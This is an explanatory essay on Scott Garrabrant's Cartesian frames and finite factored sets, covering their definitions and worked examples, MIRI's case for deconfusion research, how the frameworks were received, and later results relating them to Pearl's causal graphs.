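# What Cartesian Frames and Finite Factored Sets Have Produced, and How They Were Received

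## What the two frameworks are and what they were meant to do

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are mathematical frameworks for describing agents, their choices, and the order in which facts depend on one another. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published Cartesian frames in October 2020 and finite factored sets in May 2021. The mathematics is elementary and uses sets, tables, and ways of dividing a set into parts. Neither framework came with a learning algorithm or an experiment, and readers have disagreed about what they are useful for.

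Garrabrant explained his reasons in *Finite Factored Sets*, the talk that introduced the later framework. He began with the goal of reducing existential risk, which led him to aligning advanced AI, then to becoming less confused about agency and optimization, and finally to a theory of agents that are part of the environment they are optimizing.

That problem is called embedded agency. Textbook models put the decision-maker outside its world, as a chess player sits outside the board, with one fixed channel for perception and another for action. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and its predictions about the future help bring that future about.

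### Cartesian frames

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the opening post of Garrabrant's 2020 series, names two faults in the usual models. They take the split between agent and environment as given, and they assume one particular way of carving the world into variables, with no means of switching to another. His replacement is very sparse. It begins with a set W of possible worlds, where a "world" is a whole history of how things go, at whatever level of detail suits the problem. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides, defines a frame over W as a triple (A, E, ·): a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule · that combines one of each into a world. When the sets are finite, a table holds everything. In his running example an agent either carries an umbrella or does not, and has no chance to look outside first:

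| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| no umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The table doesn't specify any sensors, motors, goals or clock. Garrabrant hoped to recover input, output and time from the pattern of its cells, so that these concepts would depend less on exactly where someone draws the boundary around the agent.

Cartesian frames describe an agent by what it can control instead of by its outputs. An agent can ensure a property of worlds if some row has that property in every cell, and can prevent it if some row has it in no cell. The agent controls the property if it can do both. The agent in the table controls whether it has an umbrella but not the weather.

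Observation takes the place of input, and its definition is less obvious. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches one of them in worlds with the property and the other in worlds without it. The agent above does not observe rain, because no row amounts to "umbrella if it rains, none if it is sunny". Letting it see the weather means adding rows:

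| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| always umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| never umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| umbrella only if rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| umbrella only if sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

This agent observes rain. Unlike the blind agent, it also controls whether its umbrella-carrying matches the weather. If we add a column for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, with the same world in every row, the agent controls nothing, because it cannot prevent any property that is true of the meteor world or ensure any property that is false of it.

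Garrabrant proved from these definitions that no agent controls anything it observes, as long as there is at least one possible environment. If an agent observes a property, every column of its table lies wholly inside the property or wholly outside it, so no row can ensure the property while another prevents it. An agent with total control therefore observes nothing, while an agent with only one option observes everything because it satisfies the definition automatically. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this sounds backwards and explains that "observing" here means only having something to condition one's choices on.

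The same set of worlds can have many frames, and much of the theory concerns the relations between them. Transposing a table swaps agent and environment. The sum of two agents can choose any option that either of them has, and their tensor can do whatever the two could do as a team. One agent can also be a subagent of another. Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces, as Garrabrant pointed out from the start, and he added the interpretation in terms of agency. The later paper *Cartesian Frames* (2021) presents the theory as a calculus of sets of acts, based on the assumption that an agent chooses freely among its available actions.

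### Partitions, factors and history

Finite factored sets grew out of a complaint about causal graphs, the diagrams of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect that are the standard tool of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl showed that the pattern of statistical independence among variables often reveals which way the arrows run. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, admired this but objected that somebody has to supply the variables. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, reasons from the wrong ones. Including every variable that could be defined on the set of outcomes would avoid this problem, but many of those variables would be exact functions of others, and Pearl's method, as presented in the early chapters of his book *Causality*, cannot infer causes among such variables.

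Garrabrant's alternative rests on partitions. A partition of a set divides it into non-overlapping parts, and one can read it as a question whose possible answers are the parts. Take the set of two-bit strings, S = {00, 01, 10, 11}. Exactly three partitions divide it into two pairs:

- X, "what is the first bit?", with parts {00, 01} and {10, 11};
- Y, "what is the second bit?", with parts {00, 10} and {01, 11};
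- V, "do the bits match?", with parts {00, 11} and {01, 10}.

A factorization of S is a set of partitions, called factors, each with more than one part, such that choosing one answer to each always picks out exactly one element of S. A finite factored set is S together with a factorization. X and Y form a factorization, since the first and second bits determine the string. X and V form another, since, for example, the only string that starts with 0 and has bits that don't match is 01. So do Y and V. The fourth and last factorization is the trivial one, whose single factor D is the question "which string is it?". A set of prime size has only a trivial factorization, but a set of six elements has 61 factorizations and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences had no entry for this count, and he added one.

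Choosing a factorization means choosing which questions are basic. In an interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021), Garrabrant described the factors as a preferred basis and, where probabilities are involved, as independent sources of randomness. Every other question is derived from the basic ones, and the theory defines which ones.

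The history of a question, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that settles it. Two more definitions follow at once. X and Y are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X is before Y if h(X) is contained in h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also has a factor that h(X) lacks. The two-bit set gives a different picture under each factorization:

| Factors | h(X) | h(Y) | h(V) | Orthogonal pair | Strict order |
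|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | X and Y | X and Y before V |
| X, V | {X} | {X, V} | {V} | X and V | X and V before Y |
| Y, V | {Y, V} | {Y} | {V} | Y and V | Y and V before X |
| D | {D} | {D} | {D} | none | none |

The four strings alone give no reason to prefer one row over another. Whether one question comes "before" another depends on the factored set. It does if it needs no factors beyond those the other needs.

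The word "time" looks more natural in the talk's larger example, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die from step to step by a fixed rule. The starting board determines the whole game, so Garrabrant made each cell's starting state a factor. The history of a cell one step later is a block of nine starting cells, and at later steps the block is larger. One cell is before another when its block lies inside the other's. Garrabrant compared histories to past light cones in physics, where the cone of an earlier event sits inside that of a later one.

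Evidence changes histories. Suppose it is known that the true element lies in some subset E of S. The history of X given E is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions:

1. Among the elements of E, the answers to the factors in H settle X.
2. Taking the answers to the factors in H from one element of E, and the answers to all remaining factors from another, always yields an element of E.

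The second condition is harder to understand, and in the talk Garrabrant offered no intuition for it beyond noting that without it there would be no unique smallest set. Suppose the factors are two bits, X and Y, and the evidence is that they match, so E = {00, 11}. For the history of X given E, the set {X} trivially meets condition 1. It fails condition 2 because combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which is outside E. The set {Y} fails in the same way, so the history of X given E is {X, Y}, as is the history of Y given E. The bits were orthogonal before, but they are no longer orthogonal given E, as expected, since each bit now determines the other.

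Evidence can also make questions orthogonal. Given that the first bit is 0, the history of V shrinks from {X, Y} to {Y}. In the Game of Life example, two cells have blocks that overlap in a couple of starting cells, and knowing the values of those starting cells makes the two orthogonal. Two questions are orthogonal given a third question Z if, for every answer to Z, their histories given that answer share no factor.

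### The fundamental theorem

So far probability has played no part. Garrabrant's main theorem brings it in. Call P a distribution on a factored set F if it treats the factors as independent, meaning that the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of its answers to the factors. Then X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when they are conditionally independent given Z in every such distribution. In symbols:

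X ⊥ Y | Z in F if and only if, for every distribution P on F and for all answers x, y, z to X, Y, Z,

P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z).

In Pearl's theory, d-separation is the rule for determining from a causal graph which variables must be independent given others. Garrabrant designed conditional orthogonality to do the same job without a graph.

The word "every" matters because two variables with overlapping histories can still be independent under some distributions. Suppose the factors X and Y are again two coins, with the first bit 0 with probability p and the second bit 0 with probability q. The probability that the first bit is 0 and the bits match is pq. If X and V were independent, it would equal p times the overall probability of a match, which is p(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). Unless the first coin is certain to land one way, the two expressions are equal only when q is exactly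 one half, so a fair second coin makes X and V independent. Inferring orthogonality from a single observed distribution therefore requires assuming that its independences are not coincidences of this sort, and Pearl's method needs a similar assumption.

### How factored sets were to succeed Cartesian frames

By September 2021, Garrabrant was describing factored sets as having many of the benefits of Cartesian frames, along with a meaningful notion of time. He thought Cartesian frames mostly failed to provide one, although the 2020 series on them ends with a post about time.

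A factored set with two factors, together with a function that sends each of its elements to a world in W, is a Cartesian frame over W, except that nothing marks which factor is the agent and which is the environment. In the umbrella table, the two factors are the row and the column. When one agent is part of a larger one, in the sense Garrabrant calls a multiplicative subagent, the factored set has three factors: one for the subagent, one for the rest of the larger agent, and one for the environment.

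Garrabrant wanted a notion of time to get rid of loops. Filan gave the example of a Go player choosing a move. What will happen shapes what the player expects, the expectation shapes the move, and the move shapes what happens. Drawing these influences as arrows produces a loop, which a causal graph does not allow. Garrabrant attributes the loop to treating the outcome and the player's model of it as the same thing, when the model is a coarser version of the outcome. In a factored set, a coarser question never comes later than a finer one, since any factors that settle the finer question also settle the coarser one. The order can then run from model to move to outcome without a loop.

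Garrabrant told Filan that this hope had motivated much of his research for at least three years. The fix is cleanest when the model is an exact function of the outcome. He acknowledged that if the model is only a noisy guess, one would not really get the arrow.

### What Garrabrant hoped to do next

The talk and the paper both divide future work into three areas: inference, infinity and embedded agency. Garrabrant warned in the paper that some of these avenues would very likely be dead ends.

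Inference means getting an order out of data. Someone has a set Ω of observable outcomes and some facts about which questions on it are orthogonal and which are not. A model is a factored set together with a function from its elements to Ω, so that it can contain hidden detail that the observations lack. If X is strictly before Y in every model that fits the facts, the inference goes through, and Garrabrant's example with two binary variables shows that this can happen where Pearl's method infers nothing. His aims under this head were:

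- to find out whether any algorithm can decide such questions in general, which he did not know;
- to make inference efficient;
- to work from raw probabilities, with fewer assumptions about how the world divides into variables;
- to handle variables that are exact functions of one another;
- to infer which concepts are natural;
- to infer time from distributions that have no independences at all;
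- to cover data from which some filter has removed part of the outcomes.

The aim about concepts goes back to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose each symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. "Grue" symbols are the green 0s and the blue 1s, and "bleen" symbols are the rest. Colour and grue-or-bleen look symmetrical, since either can be defined from the other and the digit. This is the two-bit set again, with grue-or-bleen in place of V. If the factors are colour and digit, colour is strictly before grueness, which formalises the intuition that blue is a more basic idea than grue.

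Extending the framework to infinite sets was the most purely mathematical of the proposed research directions. Most of the results need a finite set, and the definition of history can fail without one. For example, whether an infinite string of bits contains finitely many 1s has the same answer after any finite number of bits is dropped, so no smallest set of factors settles the question. Garrabrant wanted to extend the definitions to such cases. He conjectured that the fundamental theorem holds for infinite sets with finitely many factors, but expected it to fail beyond that. Further goals were to handle continuous time and, more distantly, to find a new way of looking at physics.

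Embedded agency was the head that excited him most, and there he mainly wanted to use factored sets to model situations, in place of graphs, with no inference from data involved. The eight aims on his list run from fairly definite to loose:

- Embedded observations: a definition of observing for agents inside the world. An agent's choice observes an event if the choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, given that it does not happen, orthogonal to everything the agent cares about.
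- Counterfactability: a test for when "what if this had been otherwise?" has a clear answer.
- A successor to Cartesian frames.
- Unravelling causal loops like the Go player's.
- Conditional time, in which the order of two questions can depend on the evidence.
- Logical causality: an account of which mathematical facts depend on which, drawn from logical induction, an earlier theory by Garrabrant and colleagues that assigns probabilities to sentences of mathematics.
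- Orthogonality as a simplifying assumption that an agent makes in order to decide at all.
- Conditional orthogonality as a mark of a good abstraction, meaning that the simple description screens off the complicated one from whatever the agent cares about.

Logical causality already had a known obstacle, which the two-bit set illustrates. If all four strings are equally likely, X, Y and V are pairwise independent. No factored set can make all three pairs orthogonal, because a question orthogonal to both Y and V is orthogonal to the two taken together, and Y and V together determine X. Garrabrant expected very similar distributions to turn up often in logical induction, and wrote that the framework was still far from ready for it.

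### From forum posts to papers

Both frameworks appeared first on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, and reached the preprint server arXiv some months later.

- October 2020: Garrabrant begins the series *Cartesian Frames*, which runs to twelve posts, and presents the material in slides dated 25 October.
- 30 April 2021: he adds the count of factorizations to the encyclopedia of integer sequences.
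- 23 May 2021: Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the edited talk, appears on the forum as the recommended starting point.
- 24 June 2021: Filan publishes his interview.
- 22 September 2021: the paper *Cartesian Frames* goes up on arXiv.
- 24 September 2021: Garrabrant (2021) announces both papers. The one on factored sets is almost identical to the forum version. Daniel Hermann and Josiah Lopez-Wild had rewritten the one on Cartesian frames for an audience of philosophers.

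## The view that clearer concepts are the result

Some readers count the two frameworks as progress whether or not anyone ever builds software with them, because they value the change in how people think. In their view, questions about control, observation and time that people used to discuss without getting anywhere now have definitions behind them, and someone who has learned the definitions should make fewer mistakes. MIRI calls this kind of work deconfusion, and was defending it as a research goal two years before Garrabrant began posting about Cartesian frames.

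### What MIRI meant by deconfusion

Nate Soares, one of MIRI's senior staff, wrote MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) with several colleagues. He explained that deconfusion means becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, he recalled wondering at age ten how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, though he was not as good a mathematician as they were, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out.

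The example matters because one person can pass this clarity on to others. Soares also pointed to Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and expressed that understanding in a few equations, which other people could then build on.

Soares argued that this should come before engineering because a very powerful AI will apply enormous optimization to whatever it does, so its builders need to aim it precisely. He did not think anyone, himself included, could yet say precisely what "optimization" and "aiming" mean, and he thought people could build such a system without ever finding out. Evolution produced human brains with no model of what it was doing, and humans ended up pursuing video games, ice cream and birth control instead of the spread of their genes.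 In his view, the understanding therefore won't come as a by-product of building, and it will take time because some confusions can be cleared up only after others.

He gave one example of a missing concept. Nobody fears a chess computer, partly because it reasons about a board and not about the world. But reasoning about the world is hard to define. It can't require having the true laws of physics among one's hypotheses, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the world without them.

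MIRI openly accepted that early work of this kind has no practical use. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, and Soares wrote that they weren't supposed to. He was excited that somebody could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier.

### The same argument for frames and factored sets

In *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant told his audience that, by his own aesthetic, the new subject was about as exciting as logical induction. The best case for the frameworks follows the form Soares used, which is to identify something people could not say before and show how to say it now. Cartesian frames are a clear example because they let people say what an agent controls without first deciding what its outputs are.

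In his interview with Filan, the conceptual clarification from factored sets that Garrabrant cared about most was an attitude he called variable non-realism. Suppose X′ is an exact copy of X, and Y depends on them. Anyone drawing a causal graph has to decide whether the arrow to Y starts from X or from X′. Garrabrant thinks this choice is meaningless because a variable is just the information it carries. In a factored set, X and X′ are the same partition, so there is no choice to make. Removing the question in this way is a good example of deconfusion.

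This matters when one agent simulates another, because the same computation then occurs in two places. Filan applied the idea to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and not a second box holding $1,000. Garrabrant answered that if the predictor is perfect, "what you do" is one variable that goes into both the filling of the boxes and your choice. The order of computation then differs from the order in time, but there is no loop. A loop could arise if you can also simulate the predictor and see its prediction of you. That prediction has to be simplified, because your reasoning can't contain a complete copy of itself, and a coarse description can come before the detailed one.

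### How Garrabrant connected the work to extinction risk

In the interview, Garrabrant made more modest claims than this case might suggest. He told Filan that he went back and forth on how useful embedded agency was for reducing extinction risk. Sometimes he felt that it wasn't going to be useful and he should do something else. At other times he would look at a more practical question and get stuck on the same points.

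Garrabrant's example was myopia, which means building a system that optimizes only for the near future, and which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had written about. Filan suggested that ordinary physical time would be enough, since the system could be made to care about the next ten seconds and nothing later. Garrabrant replied that nobody can look at a system and tell whether it is optimizing for the next ten seconds, because nobody can tell in general what a system is optimizing for. He also admitted that he had slightly misremembered the example, which had been more about counterfactuals and the boundary of the agent than about time. The exchange supports him only in part, because the difficulty he raised is real but a better theory of time would not obviously remove it.

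Garrabrant thought the strongest argument for factored sets was that they could serve as a theory of which concepts are good. The grue example shows how the structure of the data can favour colour over grueness. He suggested that the individual neurons of a trained network might be like grue, because they might be combinations of more basic quantities that researchers would do better to look at directly. Filan objected that finding good concepts is not the same as finding the concepts a system actually uses, although he agreed that the methods then available for picking out meaningful combinations of neurons seemed hacky. Garrabrant did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly to a network. He called it a proof of concept and a side effect of work on embedded agency.

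That side effect is also part of why he works so abstractly. While thinking about time and about agents that model themselves, he stumbled on something that might help with identifying concepts.

### How he chooses problems

Garrabrant looks for an important idea that seems to rest on something broken, then asks what the idea is made of. He describes going down one more step when the pieces don't fit together, rather than trying to reduce everything to atoms. His colleague Abram Demski was building on logical induction, but Garrabrant felt that the theory took time for granted and that he didn't yet know what time was, so he went back to work on that question.

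Factored sets came out of the same habit. After finishing Cartesian frames, he was unhappy with the rule that combines an agent's option and an environment's option into a world. He had treated the rule as basic without examining its assumption that one can change the agent's part while holding the environment's part fixed. Asking what makes such separate changes possible led him to orthogonality.

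He is also happy to keep using ideas he knows to be wrong, as long as they lead to new ones. That is a sensible way to do research, but it makes his continued interest in a concept weak evidence that the concept is right.

### The limits he described

Some of the limits he listed for Filan are technical:

- **Even odds.** The framework has to treat the independence that a fair coin produces as a coincidence, but one half is just what a reasoner with no information tends to assign. Garrabrant's tentative repair was to add symmetries to a factored set, for instance a rule that the bits of a string are interchangeable, which would restrict attention to bits that are independent and identically distributed. He did not expect the fundamental theorem to carry over in the same way.
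- **Infinite sets.** Take infinite strings of bits, with each bit a factor. If the bits are independent, the all-zeros string and the all-ones string can't both have positive probability, so "is it all zeros?" and "is it all ones?" are independent in every allowed distribution. Yet each question depends on every bit, so it makes no sense to call them orthogonal.
- **Repetition.** Inferring an order from data makes most sense for a trial that someone can repeat a huge number of times, which is not the situation of an agent living one life.

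Garrabrant admitted that he was a little more confused about how to define an agent after inventing factored sets than before. He had defined agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past because an agent models the future and acts on the model. Factored sets were supposed to give an order of time in which the future cannot affect the past, so nothing would fit that definition. He vaguely hoped to rescue it using conditional time. An agent's plan to eat causes it to drive to the shop, while in physics the drive comes before the eating, so perhaps agents are things whose internal order of events differs from the external one.

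Garrabrant's new definition of a subagent has a related oddity. If a team affects the world only through one official channel, then once you know what comes out of the channel, learning what one member thinks tells you nothing more about the world. Garrabrant therefore says that C (the member) is a subagent of D (the team) when C is orthogonal to the world given D. But orthogonality is symmetric, so if the member is a subagent of the team, the world is too. Filan proposed restricting what counts as an agent, but Garrabrant preferred not to have to decide what does.

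A defender of the deconfusion view can fairly reply that it is progress to discover that a favourite definition relied on an unexamined notion of time, even if that means losing the definition.

### What admirers said they gained

The first of twelve posts on Cartesian frames appeared on 22 October 2020, and within days a LessWrong moderator curated it, which is how the site recommends a post to all its readers. The moderator thought the formal system dealt with the confusions of embedded agency far better than the alternatives, praised the philosophical explanations around the mathematics, and predicted that the series would become an all-time favourite. At that point, the moderator was still looking forward to understanding how the frames worked.

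In LessWrong's later review of its 2020 posts, one reviewer raised his vote on the post to +9, while most of his other picks got +4. He explained that he had not grasped the idea on his first few readings, but he understood it after some examples, and it gave him a new perspective on his life. He came to see agency as the ability to force facts about the world to be true, and thought that a person who treats a constraint as fixed gives up agency over it.

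The first half of that is close to the definition of what an agent can ensure. The second half claims more than the mathematics supports. Adding a row to a table can only increase what the agent can ensure, so more options mean more agency in this sense. But the table lists the options an agent has, whatever it believes about them, so treating a constraint as negotiable adds a row only if the constraint really was negotiable.

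Praise for factored sets was more mixed. When Filan's interview was curated on LessWrong, the curator was grateful for his example of points on a plane located by two coordinates, which finally made clear what a factored set was. The talk itself has 97 comments and one review in LessWrong's list of posts tagged *Finite Factored Sets*. One reader had thought about the idea a lot over a year or two but still kept returning to causal diagrams. He wasn't sure why, though he suspected it was because he disliked combinatorics. He had found the framework easier to approach through a comment by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that related it to Pearl's.

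### Correct, new and helpful

Admirers tend to praise the concepts as correct, new and helpful all at once, and the evidence for each is different.

The proofs show what follows from the definitions, but they can't show that the definitions of "observes" and "before" capture what people meant by those words. The best evidence Garrabrant offered for that is agreement between definitions. In Cartesian frames, his very short but opaque definition of a subagent turned out to be equivalent to others that were easier to recognize, which counts in favour of the concept. The moderator and the reviewer added little to this evidence, since neither gave a case that the new definitions get right and a rival account gets wrong.

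The evidence on novelty is thinner. Since Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, only their interpretation in terms of agency could be new. For factorizations, Garrabrant relied on the fact that the sequence counting them was missing from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, which held some 300,000 others. He told Filan that he was not a particularly scholarly person and that this seemed an objective test. The absence shows that nobody had submitted the sequence, but someone could still have had the idea. The +9 reviewer found it almost impossible to believe that the sequence was missing. However, deconfusion doesn't require novelty, since what Soares's twenty-year-old learned about infinity was already known to mathematicians.

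This view depends on the claim that the concepts help. The reviewer reported that they helped him think about his own life, and Garrabrant reported that they helped him dissolve puzzles about copies and predictions. Neither kind of help yet extends to saying what would make an AI system safe, although Garrabrant hoped that it would lead there.

### What disuse would cost this view

If engineers didn't use the work in its early years, that wouldn't count against this view, since MIRI predicted it. But Soares headed that prediction by saying such work isn't useful "(yet)". He wrote that the findings must eventually reach the people who build AI systems, and that MIRI was in a hurry to reach that point before anyone built a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Even clear concepts would fail by that standard if they came too late.

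It would be more damaging if the admirers didn't use the concepts, because deconfusion is supposed to show up in how people think. There were early signs of this. The +9 reviewer said he first scored the post lower because he had forgotten the core concepts he got from it. Garrabrant told Filan that he still pictured a causal graph when working through one of his own examples of inferring time, and that he couldn't picture conditional orthogonality as well as d-separation. He called this a bad sign, though not a strong one, because the framework was new.

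That excuse was reasonable in 2021 and gets weaker every year. A defender could still say that the concepts clarified researchers' thinking and then stopped being mentioned, just as people who think clearly about infinity rarely mention Cantor. To make that convincing, they would have to name a mistake about agents that researchers stopped making after learning the frameworks. Without such cases, they would have to concede that the concepts did not make anyone less confused, even if every theorem is true and the ideas are new.

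## The view that the lasting result lies in the mathematics of causality

On another view, the main achievement of factored sets is a theorem about independence that covers cases Pearl's graphs can't represent. The theorem would keep its value even if research on embedded agency led nowhere, and someone who studies causes in medicine or economics could use it without any interest in AI alignment.

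### Christiano's reading

In May 2021, Paul Christiano posted a comment under *Finite Factored Sets* that translated the framework into terms closer to Pearl's. In a causal graph, each variable can have a noise variable of its own, a private source of randomness. Each variable is then an exact function of its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it) and its noise:

X_i = f_i(parents of X_i, U_i), with the noise variables U_i independent of one another.

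In what Pearl calls a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise variable. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) explains that if the graph has no loops, one can substitute these functions into one another until every variable is a function of the noise alone. A causal graph therefore amounts to some independent noise variables plus a restricted set of functions of them.

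Christiano read factored sets as causal models without the restriction that each variable has its own noise. The factors are the noise variables, and any deterministic function of them counts as a variable, so two variables may be exact functions of each other.

Christiano saw history as the natural replacement for a graph in recording what depends on what. In a chain A → B → C with noise variables U_A, U_B and U_C, the history of A is {U_A}, that of B is {U_A, U_B}, and that of C is {U_A, U_B, U_C}. The path of arrows from A to C becomes the inclusion of A's history in C's. Garrabrant gives the same translation in his September 2021 paper, with "before" in place of a directed path and "orthogonal" in place of having no common ancestor.

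Histories lose some of the information in the arrows. If we add an arrow straight from A to C, the function for C uses A directly, but all three histories stay the same. The difference appears only when we condition on B. In the plain chain, the history of C given B shrinks to {U_C}, which makes C orthogonal to A given B. With the extra arrow, the history of C given B still contains U_A.

Christiano also remarked that a presentation with variables would be clearer than Garrabrant's, which defined everything through partitions of a set. The two languages are equivalent, since a variable divides a set according to its values, but people who work on causality are used to random variables. Restating the framework in terms of variables makes it look much less strange and makes it easier to ask what it adds, since Pearl's followers already use noise variables and functions.

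### A mean and a noisy copy of it

In December 2024, Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues made the change Christiano had suggested, in *Factored space models*. They start from a product space Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ω_n, whose coordinates are the factors. A variable is any function on Ω, and orthogonality becomes "structural independence". They argue that causal graphs work well when someone already knows the relevant variables and these are all at one level of abstraction. But the data may be an image's pixels, while the causes of interest are the positions of objects, which are exact functions of the pixels.

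In their example, X is a vector, Y is the mean of its components, and Z is a noisy copy of Y. Z depends on both X and Y. X and Z are independent given Y, because once you know the mean, the separate components give no further information about Z. Y and Z are also independent given X, because X fixes Y and a constant is independent of everything.

To look for a graph with the same pattern, we need the rule for d-separation. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) restates it in terms of routes through the graph. A collider is a point on a route where two arrows meet head to head. Known variables block a route in either of two ways:

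- The route passes through a known variable that is not a collider on it.
- The route has a collider that is neither known nor an ancestor of anything known.

Two variables are d-separated if the known variables block every route between them. When an arrow joins two variables directly, no other variable can block it, so the argument is short:

1. X and Z are independent given Y, so no arrow joins X and Z.
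2. Y and Z are independent given X, so no arrow joins Y and Z.
3. Z therefore has no arrows at all, and the graph d-separates it from X and Y even when nothing is known.
4. But Z does depend on X and Y, so the graph is wrong.

No graph for these variables satisfies both of the conditions that Pearl's method of inferring arrows from data relies on. The natural choice, X → Y → Z, satisfies the Markov condition, because every independence it implies is true. But it misses the independence of Y and Z given X, so it fails the faithfulness condition, which requires every independence in the distribution to appear as a d-separation. Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues point out that there is generally no graph that satisfies both conditions when variables have deterministic relationships.

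A factored space handles the example easily. In a small illustrative version, X is two coins, C₁ and C₂, each showing 0 or 1. Y is their mean, and Z is a reading of Y from an instrument that sometimes adds 1. The factors are C₁, C₂ and N, where N is whether the instrument adds 1.

| What is known | History of X | History of Y | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | C₁, C₂ | C₁, C₂ | C₁, C₂, N |
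| Y = ½ | C₁, C₂ | none | N |
| X = (0, 1) | none | none | N |

With nothing known, all the histories overlap, so no two of the variables are independent. Given Y = ½, the histories of X and Z share no factor. If Y is 0 or 1, the mean determines both coins, so the history of X is empty and again shares no factor with that of Z. Given X, the history of Y is empty, so it can't overlap with any other. The factored space therefore gives exactly the independences in the example.

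### Rain and wet pavement as three factors

Factored spaces only generalise causal graphs if every graph can become a factored space without losing anything. Take the graph "rain causes wet pavement", with one arrow between two yes-or-no variables. The obvious way to convert it is to use one factor for the rain and one for the pavement's noise. Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues use a more detailed construction, which gives each variable a separate factor for every combination of its parents' values. Rain has no parents and gets one factor. Wetness has one parent with two values and gets two:

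- R: does it rain?
- W₁: is the pavement wet if it rains?
- W₀: is the pavement wet if it does not rain?

The pavement's actual state is the answer to W₁ when it rains and the answer to W₀ when it doesn't. The space has eight elements, although rain and wetness have only four combinations.

Suppose the three answers are "yes" with probabilities p, q₁ and q₀, independently of one another. Then the probability of rain and a wet pavement is p·q₁, and the probability of a wet pavement without rain is (1 − p)·q₀. By choosing p, q₁ and q₀, we can get any joint distribution of rain and wetness, just as we can with a graph that has an arrow between them. The history of rain is {R} and the history of wetness is {R, W₁, W₀}, so rain is strictly before wetness. If we know that it rained, the history of wetness shrinks to {W₁}.

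The same method works for a graph of any size, and the resulting product distributions give exactly the distributions that the graph permits. But the number of factors can grow quickly, because a variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k factors, compared with only k arrows in the graph.

Every element of the space also specifies what the pavement would have done in the other kind of weather, and the model treats W₁ and W₀ as independent. Nobody can check this independence, because no pavement is both rained on and not rained on at the same moment. The assumption does no harm if we only want to know which observable variables are independent, but it would matter if someone used the model to decide whether a particular pavement would have stayed dry without the rain.

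### Two axioms that separate the theories

Researchers compare notions of independence by the rules they obey. Ordinary statistical independence, d-separation and structural independence all share four basic rules, known as the semigraphoid axioms. One of these, for example, is that if A is independent of B, then B is independent of A. The three notions differ on two further rules:

- **Intersection:** if A is independent of B given C and D, and A is independent of D given C and B, then A is independent of B and D together given C.
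- **Composition:** if A is independent of B given C, and A is independent of D given C, then A is independent of B and D together given C.

| | Intersection | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Independence in one distribution | can fail | can fail |
| d-separation | always holds | always holds |
| Structural independence | can fail | always holds |

The intersection axiom fails in the example of the mean. The noisy copy is independent of the vector given the mean, and of the mean given the vector, but it depends on the two together. This happens whenever two variables carry the same relevant information, because each makes the other redundant. In his talk, Garrabrant called intersection an axiom "you shouldn't have even wanted in the first place".

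Intersection also strengthens the argument against graphs. D-separation obeys it in a graph of any size, so adding hidden variables doesn't solve the problem in the example. Any graph that d-separates Z from X given Y, and Z from Y given X, also d-separates Z from both X and Y without conditioning on anything.

For ordinary independence, the intersection property holds when every combination of values has positive probability, and many textbook results assume this condition. A variable that is an exact function of others violates it. For example, two coins can't show (0, 1) while their mean is 1.

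Ordinary independence doesn't always satisfy composition. When two fair coins are flipped, for example, whether they match is independent of each coin but not of both together. Structural independence obeys composition because the history of two questions taken together is the union of their histories. It therefore can't reproduce the pattern in the coin example, and neither can d-separation.

### The theorem and half of its proof

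Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer and colleagues restate the 2021 fundamental theorem for random variables on a finite factored space. In their version, X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Mayer soon extended the theory to infinite spaces in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024).

The easy direction, called soundness, is that X and Y are independent if their histories share no factor. We fix a value z and let E be the set of elements where Z = z, which we can assume has positive probability. Let H be the history of X given E, and write each element of the space as a pair (a, b), where a gives its values on the factors in H and b gives its values on the others.

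1. By the definition of history, combining a from one element of E with b from another always gives an element of E. So E is a product A × B, where A is a set of possible values of a and B a set of possible values of b.
2. The factors are independent, so P(a, b) = P(a)·P(b).
3. Inside E, therefore, P(a, b | E) = (P(a) / P(A))·(P(b) / P(B)). Learning that Z = z has not made a and b dependent.
4. Inside E, a settles X. The history of Y given E contains no factor from H, so b settles Y.
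5. Functions of independent quantities are independent, so X and Y are independent given Z = z.

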